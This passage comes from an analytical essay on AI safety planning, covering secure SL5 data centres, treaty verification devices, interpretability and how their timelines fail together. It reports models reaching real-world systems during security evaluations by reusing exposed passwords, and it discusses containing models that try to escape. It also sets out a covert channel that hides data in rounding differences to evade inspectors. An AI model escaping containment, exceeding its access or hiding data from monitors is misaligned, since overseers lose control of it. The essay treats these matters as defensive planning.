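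Size seems to matter less. The data firm SynMax reviewed 138 US projects, which made up 82% of the capacity added in 2025, and found that the largest campuses often went up at least as fast as smaller ones. It credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary infrastructure that lets companies switch on chips before the building is finished. An SL5 site would probably lose some of this speed, because custom shielding departs from the standard design and a company cannot run its most sensitive model in an unfinished building.

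Much of the work does not require a new site.

| Work | Possible on an existing site? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data, approved code only, two-person sign-off | Yes | Probably months |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | Yes | No figure in the standard |
| Shielded racks | Probably | No figure in the standard |
| Shielded, windowless rooms | Sometimes, though builders do it best during construction | Companies must plan years ahead |
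| Transformers and switchgear | Needed mainly for new sites | 12 to 24 months or more |
| New security features in chips | Yes, once the chips exist | More than two years |

The last figure is the practitioner's estimate of how long it would take to change a chip's die to include a treaty device. If it also holds for security features, a company that requested such features in December 2026 would receive the chips after December 2028. Electrical equipment ordered in the same month would arrive between December 2027 and December 2028. The chips would then be on the critical path, and 2029 would be the realistic end of the Task Force's range, which is too late for automated researchers that arrive in 2028.

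Engineers can avoid some of the wait. On current chips, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Instead of waiting for better hardware, a company could allow only large, fixed blocks of code that it has checked for this problem, although its engineers would find them harder to work with. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking that a model's outputs are genuine, which needs no new building and could increase the time needed for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The paper presents this as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, but only as a foundation for SL5.

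### Where companies and governments stand

Companies do not publish full accounts of their defences. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 taskforce, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 security does unless something changes.

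Some companies refer loosely to RAND's levels in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends roughly SL2 for the first models that would give meaningful help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company reasons that a leak could do great damage but that society could adapt, so higher levels would probably hinder innovation more than is justified. It also says it is referring to RAND's goals and principles rather than RAND's list of concrete measures, so outsiders have no checklist for testing whether it meets the level.

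OpenAI has tightened security as its models have improved. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it introduced stricter isolation, more monitoring and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI sells Astra to the public, and the SL5 draft permits no publicly accessible systems on the secure network. A company that moved a model like Astra to SL5 would have to stop selling it, or at least stop selling it from that network. Companies may be preparing for SL5 without adopting it more because of the lost income than because of any engineering problem.

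Anthropic's and OpenAI's security staff have contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement.

In the summer of 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released SP 800-239, draft guidance on the security of AI data centres, and took comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is voluntary for private companies, although NIST's publications have often ended up in federal contracts. The draft covers computing, storage and access, but leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. Those are largely the items that the SL5 Task Force thinks companies must start first.

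The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, two levels below what Plan A's later stages would need. It also lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the Task Force on adapting ICD 705 to AI data centres. A company that started a secure building in December 2026 would therefore be working from rules written for offices that hold classified papers, and might have to rebuild parts of the building when specialists agree on a version for data centres. Nobody has settled who should certify the building either. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief do it, but lists the value of such a certificate as an open question.

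### A target that moves

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, a result that bears on every level of the scale. The network has stronger defences than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised it in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

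Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. A company with alert defenders would presumably be harder to break into, and an SL5 network would be harder still, since it has no outside connection for an attacker to start from. The result is most worrying for companies at SL2 or SL3, whose defences assume that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive.

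Other evidence points to the same trend. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By September, however, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

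Thieves may not have to wait long for AI tools without safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with freely downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the leading models' most recent jumps.

AI is improving so quickly that the designers of a secure facility can only guess at the abilities of the attackers it will face when it opens. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Later models exceeded even the faster trend. Over a two-year construction project, abilities would grow eightfold at the first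 rate and about 34-fold at the second.

A more skilful hacker can find new flaws in software, but cannot push more data through a hardware limit that works as intended or pick up a signal that the shielding has absorbed. Physical controls should therefore stay effective longer than most of the measures a company could add in its last six months, which strengthens the case for starting with the slow items. Physical controls can still fail, since an AI might help a spy find a flaw in a chip's design or deceive an employee.

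Attacks can also come from the models inside a facility. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The first version of the SL5 standard has no controls specific to a model that is trying to escape, although most defences against spies would also hinder one. Plan A needs such controls, so part of the specification for its data centres does not exist yet.

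### Whether the research has to wait

Companies already do sensitive research in poorly secured buildings. Whether they should wait for secure ones depends partly on how much of their lead they would lose by waiting. Suppose a company has a 12-month lead, and spies have a 30% chance of stealing its work within a year. Both numbers are invented, though the first is within the range of published estimates for how long China would take to catch up if America stood still. If the company keeps working in the poorly secured building for a year, its expected loss is at most 3.6 months of lead. If it stops for a year until a secure building is ready, it loses all 12 months, because its rival keeps working. Judged only by the lead, waiting is worse unless theft is nearly certain.

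Theft can shorten a lead, but if the stolen model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm also falls on everyone, and the company that took the risk bears only a little of it. If the risk of theft is a constant 30% a year, the chance of at least one theft within two years is 51%. The actual annual risk probably rises over time as attackers improve and the models become more valuable.

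During an international pause, a company can wait for a secure facility without losing its lead, because its rivals are waiting too. Plan A's opening pause relies on this. Without a deal, a company that waited could lose its lead, so hardly any would be able to delay sensitive research until the facility was finished.

Security also slows down the research it protects. The SL5 draft requires interpretability work on the most sensitive models to happen inside the enclaves, where researchers may not write and run code interactively. They must test each program and get it approved before running it, a serious handicap in a field that advances largely by experiment. The draft also bans direct links between enclaves at different sites, so a company that trained one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the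 top two levels of protection for methods to also limit travel, communication and remote work. Thiergart says that government-style compartments, in which people know only their own part of a project, would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart also says that official clearances take too long and that few engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

If all this slowed research by 25%, the company in the example would lose three months of lead a year, nearly as much as it expected to lose to theft. Nobody has measured the actual slowdown, which could determine whether SL5 is worthwhile for a company in a race. A trial in one research group could measure it cheaply.

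The AI Futures Project would avoid much of this burden by making research methods public, since they are the hardest thing to guard. Under its Plan A, this transparency would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Plan A argues that a secret race would end with a tiny group of people controlling the only superintelligences for some months, and that countries can enforce limits on one another only if they can see what is going on. Companies would not have to stop engineers from discussing published methods. The weights would stay secret, but they are easier to protect because a company can keep them in a few places and few people need to read them in full.

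Publication also has drawbacks. Some methods make dangerous abilities easier to acquire, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Outside a deal, a company that published everything would give up its lead even if nothing were stolen. Even within a deal, cheats would benefit from the published methods. If Plan A's inspectors missed 150,000 chips and methods kept improving at the historical rate, those chips could do the work of about 3.4 million after three years. The slowdown would presumably reduce that rate, but MIRI's treaty deals with the problem more directly by banning the research.

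Openness therefore makes some of the most burdensome personnel rules unnecessary, but companies still need secure rooms, better chips and protection against sabotage before they train models that can do most AI research on their own. Safety work on weaker models doesn't strictly depend on these protections, since a theft would do limited damage and the findings are often worth publishing anyway.

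Research depends most on a secure facility when the facility has to contain an AI that may have bad aims. Starting the research early in a weak building defeats the purpose, because a single escape could be irreversible. Thiergart does not believe that any facility could hold a superintelligence indefinitely, and expects containment only to buy time for a better solution.

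## Calculating how the chains fail together

A plan could reach its deadline with no way to check a treaty, no good evidence that its models are safe and no data centre secure against spies. This could happen in three ways. Failure can pass along a chain. If engineers never finish the verification device, installers have nothing to install, and the treaty can't be put into practice however well diplomats negotiated it. One deadline can also cut short several unrelated chains. If AI reaches a dangerous capability a year early, the builders of a secure data centre and the researchers studying a model's activations both lose a year, though neither group depends on the other. Chains can also compete for the same people or equipment, so one may finish late because another took its engineers.

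When several safeguards are running late, the remedy depends on whether they are waiting for the same step. Speeding up the slowest step helps the safeguards that are waiting for it, but not a separate chain that was too long to begin with. A planner can ask whether finishing the slowest safeguard tomorrow would let the others finish sooner. If it would not, they probably have only the deadline in common.

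### With fixed durations

Suppose, for illustration, that the verification chain takes 33 months (as in the treaty example), the interpretability chain 30 and the secure-facilities chain 36. The table shows each chain's float in months. Negative numbers mean the chain is late.

| Chain | Length | Deadline in 36 months | Deadline in 30 months | Deadline in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 33 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
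| Interpretability | 30 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Secure facilities | 36 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

All three chains finish within 36 months, though building the secure data centre takes all of that time, and none finishes within 24. The chains don't depend on each other, so no failure causes another. Even if the secure data centre were ready on the first day, the treaty and the interpretability work would still miss the 24-month deadline.

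The plan loses all three safeguards as the deadline moves from 36 months to just under 30. They fail so close together because their chains take similar amounts of time. If the chains took 12, 24 and 36 months instead, a 24-month deadline would still leave two safeguards in place.

If we add one hard arrow, so that the interpretability work cannot start until the secure facilities are ready, that path takes 36 + 30 = 66 months. With a 36-month deadline, verification and security still finish on time, but interpretability is 30 months late, and every month the builders lose delays the researchers by another month. A donated data centre would now let the interpretability work finish on time, at month 30. With a 24-month deadline, the arrow doesn't change the number of late chains, since all three were already late.

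The arrow also makes scheduling software easy to misread. Verification has 33 months of float measured against the plan's new finish date at month 66, but only three measured against the deadline. A manager who looked at the larger number might move engineers off verification and lose a safeguard that was on schedule.

The real dependency is narrower than the one in the example. Thiergart and colleagues confine interpretability work to secure enclaves only for models that a company has designated as needing SL5, so researchers can develop and validate their methods on weaker models while the builders work. If 18 of the 30 months go to that earlier work and 12 to examining the protected model, the researchers finish at month 48 instead of month 66, which is still a year late for a 36-month deadline. If the enclaves' ban on interactive coding stretched the last 12 months to 15, they would finish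 at month 51.

### With an uncertain deadline

Nobody knows the deadline, so a planner needs probabilities. Suppose the time left is equally likely to be long or short. Each of the three chains has a 90% chance of finishing if the time is long and a 20% chance if it is short. For a given length of time, the chains succeed or fail independently. These numbers are illustrative too.

Each chain then fails 45% of the time. A planner who treated the three as independent would multiply:

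0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 9.1%

But all three face the same deadline, so the planner has to work out each case separately and then average them:

½ × (0.1)³ + ½ × (0.8)³ = 25.7%

The chance of ending up with nothing is almost three times the result of the multiplication. The same method gives the chance of every other outcome.

| Safeguards ready at the deadline | One shared deadline | If independent |
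|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| Exactly one | 20.6% | 33.4% |
| Exactly two | 17.0% | 40.8% |
| All three | 36.9% | 16.6% |

The average number of safeguards is 1.65 in both columns, but the shared deadline makes mixed results less likely and all-or-nothing results more likely.

Whether this correlation helps or hurts depends on how many safeguards the plan needs. If a plan needs only one of three layers to hold, its chance of success falls from 91% to 74%, because the layers tend to fail together. If it needs all three, its chance rises from 17% to 37%, because the layers also tend to succeed together. If it needs any two, its chance falls only slightly, from 57% to 54%.

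Plan A, with its successive gates, is closer to a plan that needs all three safeguards, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give too pessimistic an estimate. The same method would be too optimistic about a company that relies on having several backups. Neither plan benefits from having less time. The comparison is only with independent failures at the same 45% rate.

When one chain is late, the others are more likely to be late too, because a missed deadline is evidence that time was short. In this example, if verification misses the deadline, the chance that security also misses it rises from 45% to 72%, even though neither chain affects the other.

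### Common causes and merging paths

Reliability engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. They install several copies of a critical part so that one can fail safely, but they must also allow for a common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as a flood, disables every copy. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model became the usual way to calculate the effect of such failures because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

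In its simplest form, an engineer assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all the parts, and that the rest are independent. If each of three parts fails with probability *q*, the chance that all three fail is roughly:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³

If three pumps each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that makes all the pumps fail together, all three fail about one time in a thousand. A fourth pump would hardly help, because almost all of the risk comes from the common cause.

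A β of a little over a half reproduces the 25.7% in the deadline example. The shared deadline therefore raises the chance of total failure about as much as a flood that causes more than half of each chain's failures. In that example, adding a fourth safeguard with the same chance of finishing would lower the risk that none is finished from 25.7% to only 20.5%. If the chains were independent, the risk would fall from 9.1% to 4.1%.

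The analogy is imperfect because a flood disables everything, while each chain in the example still has a 20% chance of finishing when time is short. A beta-factor calculation fitted to the 25.7% also puts the chance that all three chains succeed at about 29%, well below the true 37%. The method was designed for backups, where the main worry is losing them all. A planner who needs every safeguard should calculate directly from the long and short cases.

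Schedulers worry about the opposite arrangement, in which several paths meet and the next step needs all of them. This added risk is called merge bias, and Kelley and Walker criticised this flaw in PERT's expected times.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that cannot open until it passes an electrical test and a plumbing test. Each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, but the chance that both do is only 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a US Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter, whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging tasks and was already five days behind schedule. With 3,920 activities left, the programme's managers had identified only one risk. Even if each of the 57 tasks had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them did would be only 56%.

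GAO's percentages assume that the paths are independent. If one cause determined whether both building tests ran late, the chance of opening on time would be 60%, not 36%. A shared deadline therefore reduces merge bias but does not remove it. In the three-chain example, when time is long, each chain has a 90% chance of finishing, but the chance that all three finish is only 73%.

For a schedule with many uncertain steps, GAO recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a possible duration for every step, calculates the finish date, and repeats this many times. Someone simulating a transition plan should also draw one deadline per run and compare every chain's finish date with it. Drawing a separate deadline for each chain, an easy mistake in a spreadsheet, would turn the 25.7% in the three-chain example back into 9.1%.

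### How soon the deadline might be

The equal odds of having a long or a short time were invented, but they are close to one side of a real disagreement. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway acceleration in AI research, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Patel puts Erdil's figure at about 20%, and Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% over the next three years.

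Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AIs could keep improving themselves without many more chips. If each generation of AIs could use the same chips much more efficiently to build a better one, they might make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up greatly after that.

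The start of 2029 is about 25 months from now, December 2026. If work on all three illustrative chains began now, interpretability would finish in June 2029, verification in September and secure facilities in December. All three would therefore be too late if an intelligence explosion happened before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of that explosion at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%. The path with the hard arrow would finish in mid-2032.

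The shared deadline still matters under Erdil's lower number. With a 20% chance of short time and everything else in the probability example unchanged, each chain fails 24% of the time. Multiplying gives a 1.4% chance that all three fail, but the correct figure is 10.3%, more than seven times as high. At equal odds, the correct figure was less than three times as high. People who expect plenty of time therefore make a proportionately larger mistake by treating their safeguards as independent. Almost all of their risk that all three chains fail comes from the unlikely case where time is short.

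Faster acceleration also brings the chains' deadlines closer together. Secure facilities have to be ready before a company automates its AI research, while evidence that the resulting AIs have good aims may not be needed until they do work that nobody can confine. At the present pace, those deadlines might be years apart, and a plan could lose one safeguard and still have time to complete the next. If ten years of progress happened in six months, the deadlines would arrive almost together.

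Other forecasters expect longer timelines, though for a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. They predicted when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

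Experts and superforecasters both gave the event an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities of 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039.

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the question being forecast. An AI could automate AI research while remaining worse than good professionals in several other occupations, or too expensive to replace them. A panel might also take years to agree that the milestone had passed. Erdil's own forecasts depend heavily on the definition, with a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion within three years but a median of 2040 for full automation. The forecast for automated AI research is the relevant one for secure facilities, but a government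 worried about mass unemployment might reasonably plan around the survey.

The panel may also have expected too little progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One near-term measure cannot settle a question about 2050, but it suggests that planners should not treat the survey's dates as cautious.

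Forecasts also move in both directions. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in early 2026 after rapid progress by Anthropic. Each revision changes the float of every chain by the same number of months, even though the work itself has not changed.

### Secure buildings that inspectors can't read

So far only the deadline and one invented arrow have connected the chains, but the chains' published designs also conflict. Thiergart and colleagues want sensitive data to stay encrypted from its source until it is inside an AI chip, whereas verification engineers want to record what goes in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the network taps in more detail. Its main design puts the tap just behind the gateway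 where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. A building that fully met the SL5 draft would have no such place in its most sensitive areas. Extra taps on the links between chips would not help, because the chips would encrypt that traffic too.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way round this. The tap would fingerprint the encrypted traffic, and the operator would keep the encryption keys along with its own records. If inspectors later chose to check that traffic, the sealed cluster would decrypt it with the stored keys. An operator that could choose its own keys might hide messages in them, so the two governments may have to generate the keys jointly at random. The operator would also have to store the keys and the traffic for as long as the agreement required, which would give spies a valuable archive to steal.

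The workaround looks feasible, but somebody has to test it, and neither chain lists that test as a step. If the test took six months, and neither the builders nor the verification engineers could settle their designs until it was done, both chains would finish six months later. In the illustrative plan, both safeguards would then miss the 36-month deadline, verification by three months and security by six.

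The SL5 draft conflicts with treaty verification on more than encryption. Its secure network has no outside connections, but a tap has to send its fingerprints to a rival government over a fibre line. The tap may also contain that government's own processor, which SL5 supplier rules would make very hard to bring into the building. Foreign inspectors would need a cleared employee beside them at all times. These conflicts don't rule out a building that is both secure and open to inspection, but they do mean that a company could finish an SL5 building on time and then have to alter it before a treaty could cover it.

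Elsewhere the two chains help each other. The largest remaining leak in the tap design is through a model's answers. Inspectors who re-run a computation have to tolerate tiny rounding differences, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. An SL5 enclave's limit on outgoing data would slow this leak as well.

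Making the chips' arithmetic exactly reproducible would close most of this leak, whether a spy inside the company or a government cheating on a treaty was exploiting it. Both chains therefore depend on whether researchers can do this, and how soon. It should appear on a chart once, with an arrow to each chain, because a planner who drew it twice would count one chance of success as two independent ones.

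### Two chains, one team

The chains also draw on the same small supply of equipment and people. For example, if a treaty and an SL5 building programme began in the same year, both would order power-line filters, which suppliers make only in small numbers.

The shortage of people is probably worse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of Cankaya's working draft, lists a lack of people and of a shared vision among the things holding up AI verification research. For expertise on hidden signals, it points readers to the SL5 Task Force and to AI companies' security teams, the same people who would have to secure the companies' own buildings. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Buying more parts would therefore not speed it up much.

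Some people have already worked on both chains. Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, used to be research lead of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, according to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*. While there, she co-wrote one of the main studies of treaty verification. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments include Kristian Rönn, chief executive of Lucid Computing, whose monitoring equipment is used in one of the two verification pilots. This overlap should make it easier to find and settle conflicts like the one over encryption, but it also means one project may lose an expert when the other hires one.

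Suppose the verification and security chains compete for one team of hardware-security engineers, and each chain includes 12 months of work that only that team can do. All other work can go on as planned, and the deadline is 36 months away.

| What the team does | Verification finishes | Security finishes | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification first | Month 33 | Month 48 | Verification |
| Security first | Month 45 | Month 36 | Security |
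| Half its time on each | Month 45 | Month 48 | Neither |

A separate chart for each chain would show both finishing on time. Only a planner who combined the charts would notice that the same engineers were booked on both. Splitting the engineers' time equally is the worst division, though it looks the fairest, because each chain's 12 months of work with them then takes 24 months and both chains miss the deadline.

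This kind of competition has the opposite effect from a shared deadline, because one chain's success makes the other's failure more likely. A plan that needs both chains is therefore worse off than if they were independent, while a plan that needs only one can put the whole team on that one. But someone has to choose which chain gets the team, and different employers usually run the two chains. If forecasts suddenly shortened, competition would increase, since every project would try to hire the same people at the same time.

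### What the numbers leave out

All these calculations treat an unfinished safeguard as worthless, but most unfinished safeguards still give some protection. A company that reaches only SL4 by the deadline can still stop most attackers. Interpretability researchers who are 24 months into a 30-month programme may not be able to show that a model is safe, but they can already catch some of its deceptions. Partly installed taps are worth less, because a cheating government can move its forbidden work to buildings that don't have them yet, although it would lose time and chips by moving. The 25.7% chance that no chain finishes is therefore not the chance of catastrophe. Finishing doesn't guarantee safety either, because a completed device can turn out to have a flaw.

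The size of the effect depends on how much the deadline changes each chain's chance of finishing. If each chain had a 70% chance of finishing with a long deadline and a 40% chance with a short one, each would still fail 45% of the time, but the chance of all three failing would be about 12%, not much above the 9.1% for independent failures. The difference is large when most chains would easily meet the long deadline but be very unlikely to meet the short one. The illustrative chains, which all take between 30 and 36 months, fit that description if the deadline is either at least three years away or less than two.

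The durations are guesses, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. People who estimate how long new technology will take tend to leave out the same things, such as failed tests, late suppliers and staff who resign. If every step in the illustrative plan took 25% longer than expected, interpretability would finish at month 37.5, verification at about month 41 and security at month 45. All three would miss a 36-month deadline even if it had not moved.

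## Ways to shorten a chain or gain time

A planner whose chart shows every chain finishing after the deadline has six options.

| Option | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Start slow steps early | Money, if nobody ends up needing the result | Buyers keep changing the specification after ordering |
| Crash a step by spending more on it | Money and experts' time | Spending rises but the finish date does not move |
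| Fast-track, by overlapping steps planned in sequence | Rework | Testers face pressure to pass what factories have already made |
| Accept a weaker substitute | Some cheating or danger goes unnoticed | Nobody can name what the substitute would miss |
| Narrow the aim | Whatever the narrower version leaves out | Risky work moves to the part left out |
| Move the deadline | AI's benefits arrive later, and rivals may catch up | Unused progress builds up behind the limit |

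Starting early is the most dependable way to gain time, because each month of earlier work saves a month without requiring any new invention. But with a deadline 24 months away, the latest start dates for all three illustrative chains have already passed.

Substitutes and narrower aims can still help at that point. Governments could send inspectors instead of waiting for devices, or a company could write a safety case for a research agent in a sealed building and leave other uses for later. People may forget what they gave up, so before adopting the weaker version, a planner can write down what it would fail to catch and when the full version will replace it.

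### Making vaccines before the trials ended

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is a well-documented case of fast-tracking. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and wanted the first doses by January 2021. Companies usually wait for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine, because many candidates fail. The programme paid them to start while the trials were still running. On 11 August 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion. Moderna's final-stage trial had begun two weeks earlier, and regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

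Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of the programme's leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this approach raised the financial risk but not the risk of an unsafe product. The Congressional Budget Office put the government's commitments at about $19 billion by early 2021. These included up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine and about $2 billion for Sanofi and GSK's, neither of which US regulators ever authorised.

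Manufacturing still fell behind. GAO's February 2021 review found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. At a Baltimore factory making two vaccines at once, workers contaminated one with an ingredient of the other and ruined up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later concluded that failures at the company running the factory had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses.

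The treaty device could follow the same pattern. Installers could begin at month 12, while the red team was still attacking the device, instead of at month 18. If the device passed, the treaty would come into operation at month 27 instead of month 33. If the red team found a fatal flaw at month 18, the governments would lose the money spent on six months of manufacturing and installation. The installers would have to start again, but no later than under the original plan, since any redesign would take equally long.

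Fast-tracking works only if the testers stay independent. Vaccine makers could not overrule the regulator, however many doses were waiting in warehouses. A company that had already installed 50,000 devices could much more easily overrule a red team it employed. Fast-tracking is also unsuitable where nobody can redo the work, for example if a model escapes because a company ran it before its containment was ready.

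Warp Speed also had an early start, because scientists had already spent years on related coronaviruses and on the technology in Moderna's vaccine. No amount of money in 2020 could have replaced those years of work.

### Adding money and people

When a planner crashes a schedule, the order matters. For each step on the critical path, the planner works out the extra cost of each month saved:

(crash cost − normal cost) ÷ (normal duration − crash duration)

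Suppose the treaty's installers could save four months for $20 million and its designers could save four months for $80 million. Each month saved would cost $5 million for the installers and $20 million for the designers, so the planner pays the installers first. Paying the diplomats to work faster would not shorten the schedule, because their work already has float.

Spending more on people often doesn't speed up a project in proportion to the money spent. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

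Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and it depends heavily on timing. Suppose a team of ten engineers takes on ten more. The newcomers need three months of training, and each takes up half of one engineer's time until then. Ignoring the extra coordination, the results are:

| Work left for the original ten | Time with ten newcomers |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 months |
| 6 months | 5.25 months |
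| 24 months | 14.25 months |

Hiring now for a project due in two years is therefore very effective, while hiring in its last few months is harmful.

The verification field may have to grow faster than this, perhaps by the hundredfold that *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* considers possible after an interim deal. If every specialist trained two newcomers each quarter, and the newcomers then did the same, the field would triple every quarter and grow a hundredfold in just over a year. At any time, two-thirds of its members would have finished training within the past quarter.

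### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some research may not speed up even with a large, well-trained team. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, divided alignment research into work that many people can do in parallel and work that takes serial time because each idea depends on the one before. Soares thought serial time was scarcer. A project that greatly advances alignment could therefore still be harmful on balance if it also speeds up AI, because it leaves less serial time, which extra researchers can't replace.

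Suppose alignment requires ten insights, each of which takes a good researcher a year, and nobody can start work on one until someone has reached the previous one. Even a thousand researchers would need about ten years, though they might reach some insights sooner by trying several ideas at once.

One reply is that AI researchers can be faster as well as more numerous. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would get through ten years of thought in about five weeks. But if each insight also needed a month-long experiment, the whole sequence would take about 11 months, nearly all of it spent waiting for results. The reply also assumes that an AI could have the insights. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks it is well worth learning how to make automated alignment researchers safe, even if alignment is difficult.

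Another reply is that some years are more valuable than others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for maximising the time spent in critical windows, when AI has reached the capabilities that matter most. Researchers in such a window can study the dangerous systems directly instead of guessing what they'll be like. Soares's point is stronger for theory that people can work on today than for work that needs a model nobody has built yet.

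### What AI labour can speed up

AI researchers are the main hope for shortening the chains, but they speed up only the research. A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much that limits the gain. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

In a 36-month chain with 12 months of research, *p* is one-third. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, those 12 months shrink to 1.2 and the chain takes 25.2 months. Even if the research took no time, the chain would still take 24 months.

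The three chains contain very different amounts of research. The division into months below is illustrative.

| Chain | Research | Construction, procurement and negotiation | Months of research | Length after a tenfold research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Finding a signal, designing the device | Manufacture, installation, operating agreement; the red team's tests also stay at their old speed here | 12 of 33 | 22.2 months |
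| Interpretability | Methods, validation, examining the model | Outside review, getting reviewers access | 24 of 30 | 8.4 months |
| Secure facilities | Designing chips, shielding and controls on escaping models | Building, electrical equipment, chip manufacture, staff vetting | 6 of 36 | 30.6 months |

With a 24-month deadline, verification and interpretability would now finish on time, but the secure facility would be more than six months late. This order is awkward because the facility is supposed to protect and contain the AIs doing all this research. If AIs also sped up the red team's work tenfold, the devices would be in place by month 13.8, but the diplomats would still need 18 months. Negotiation would then be the critical path, and the treaty would come into operation at month 21.

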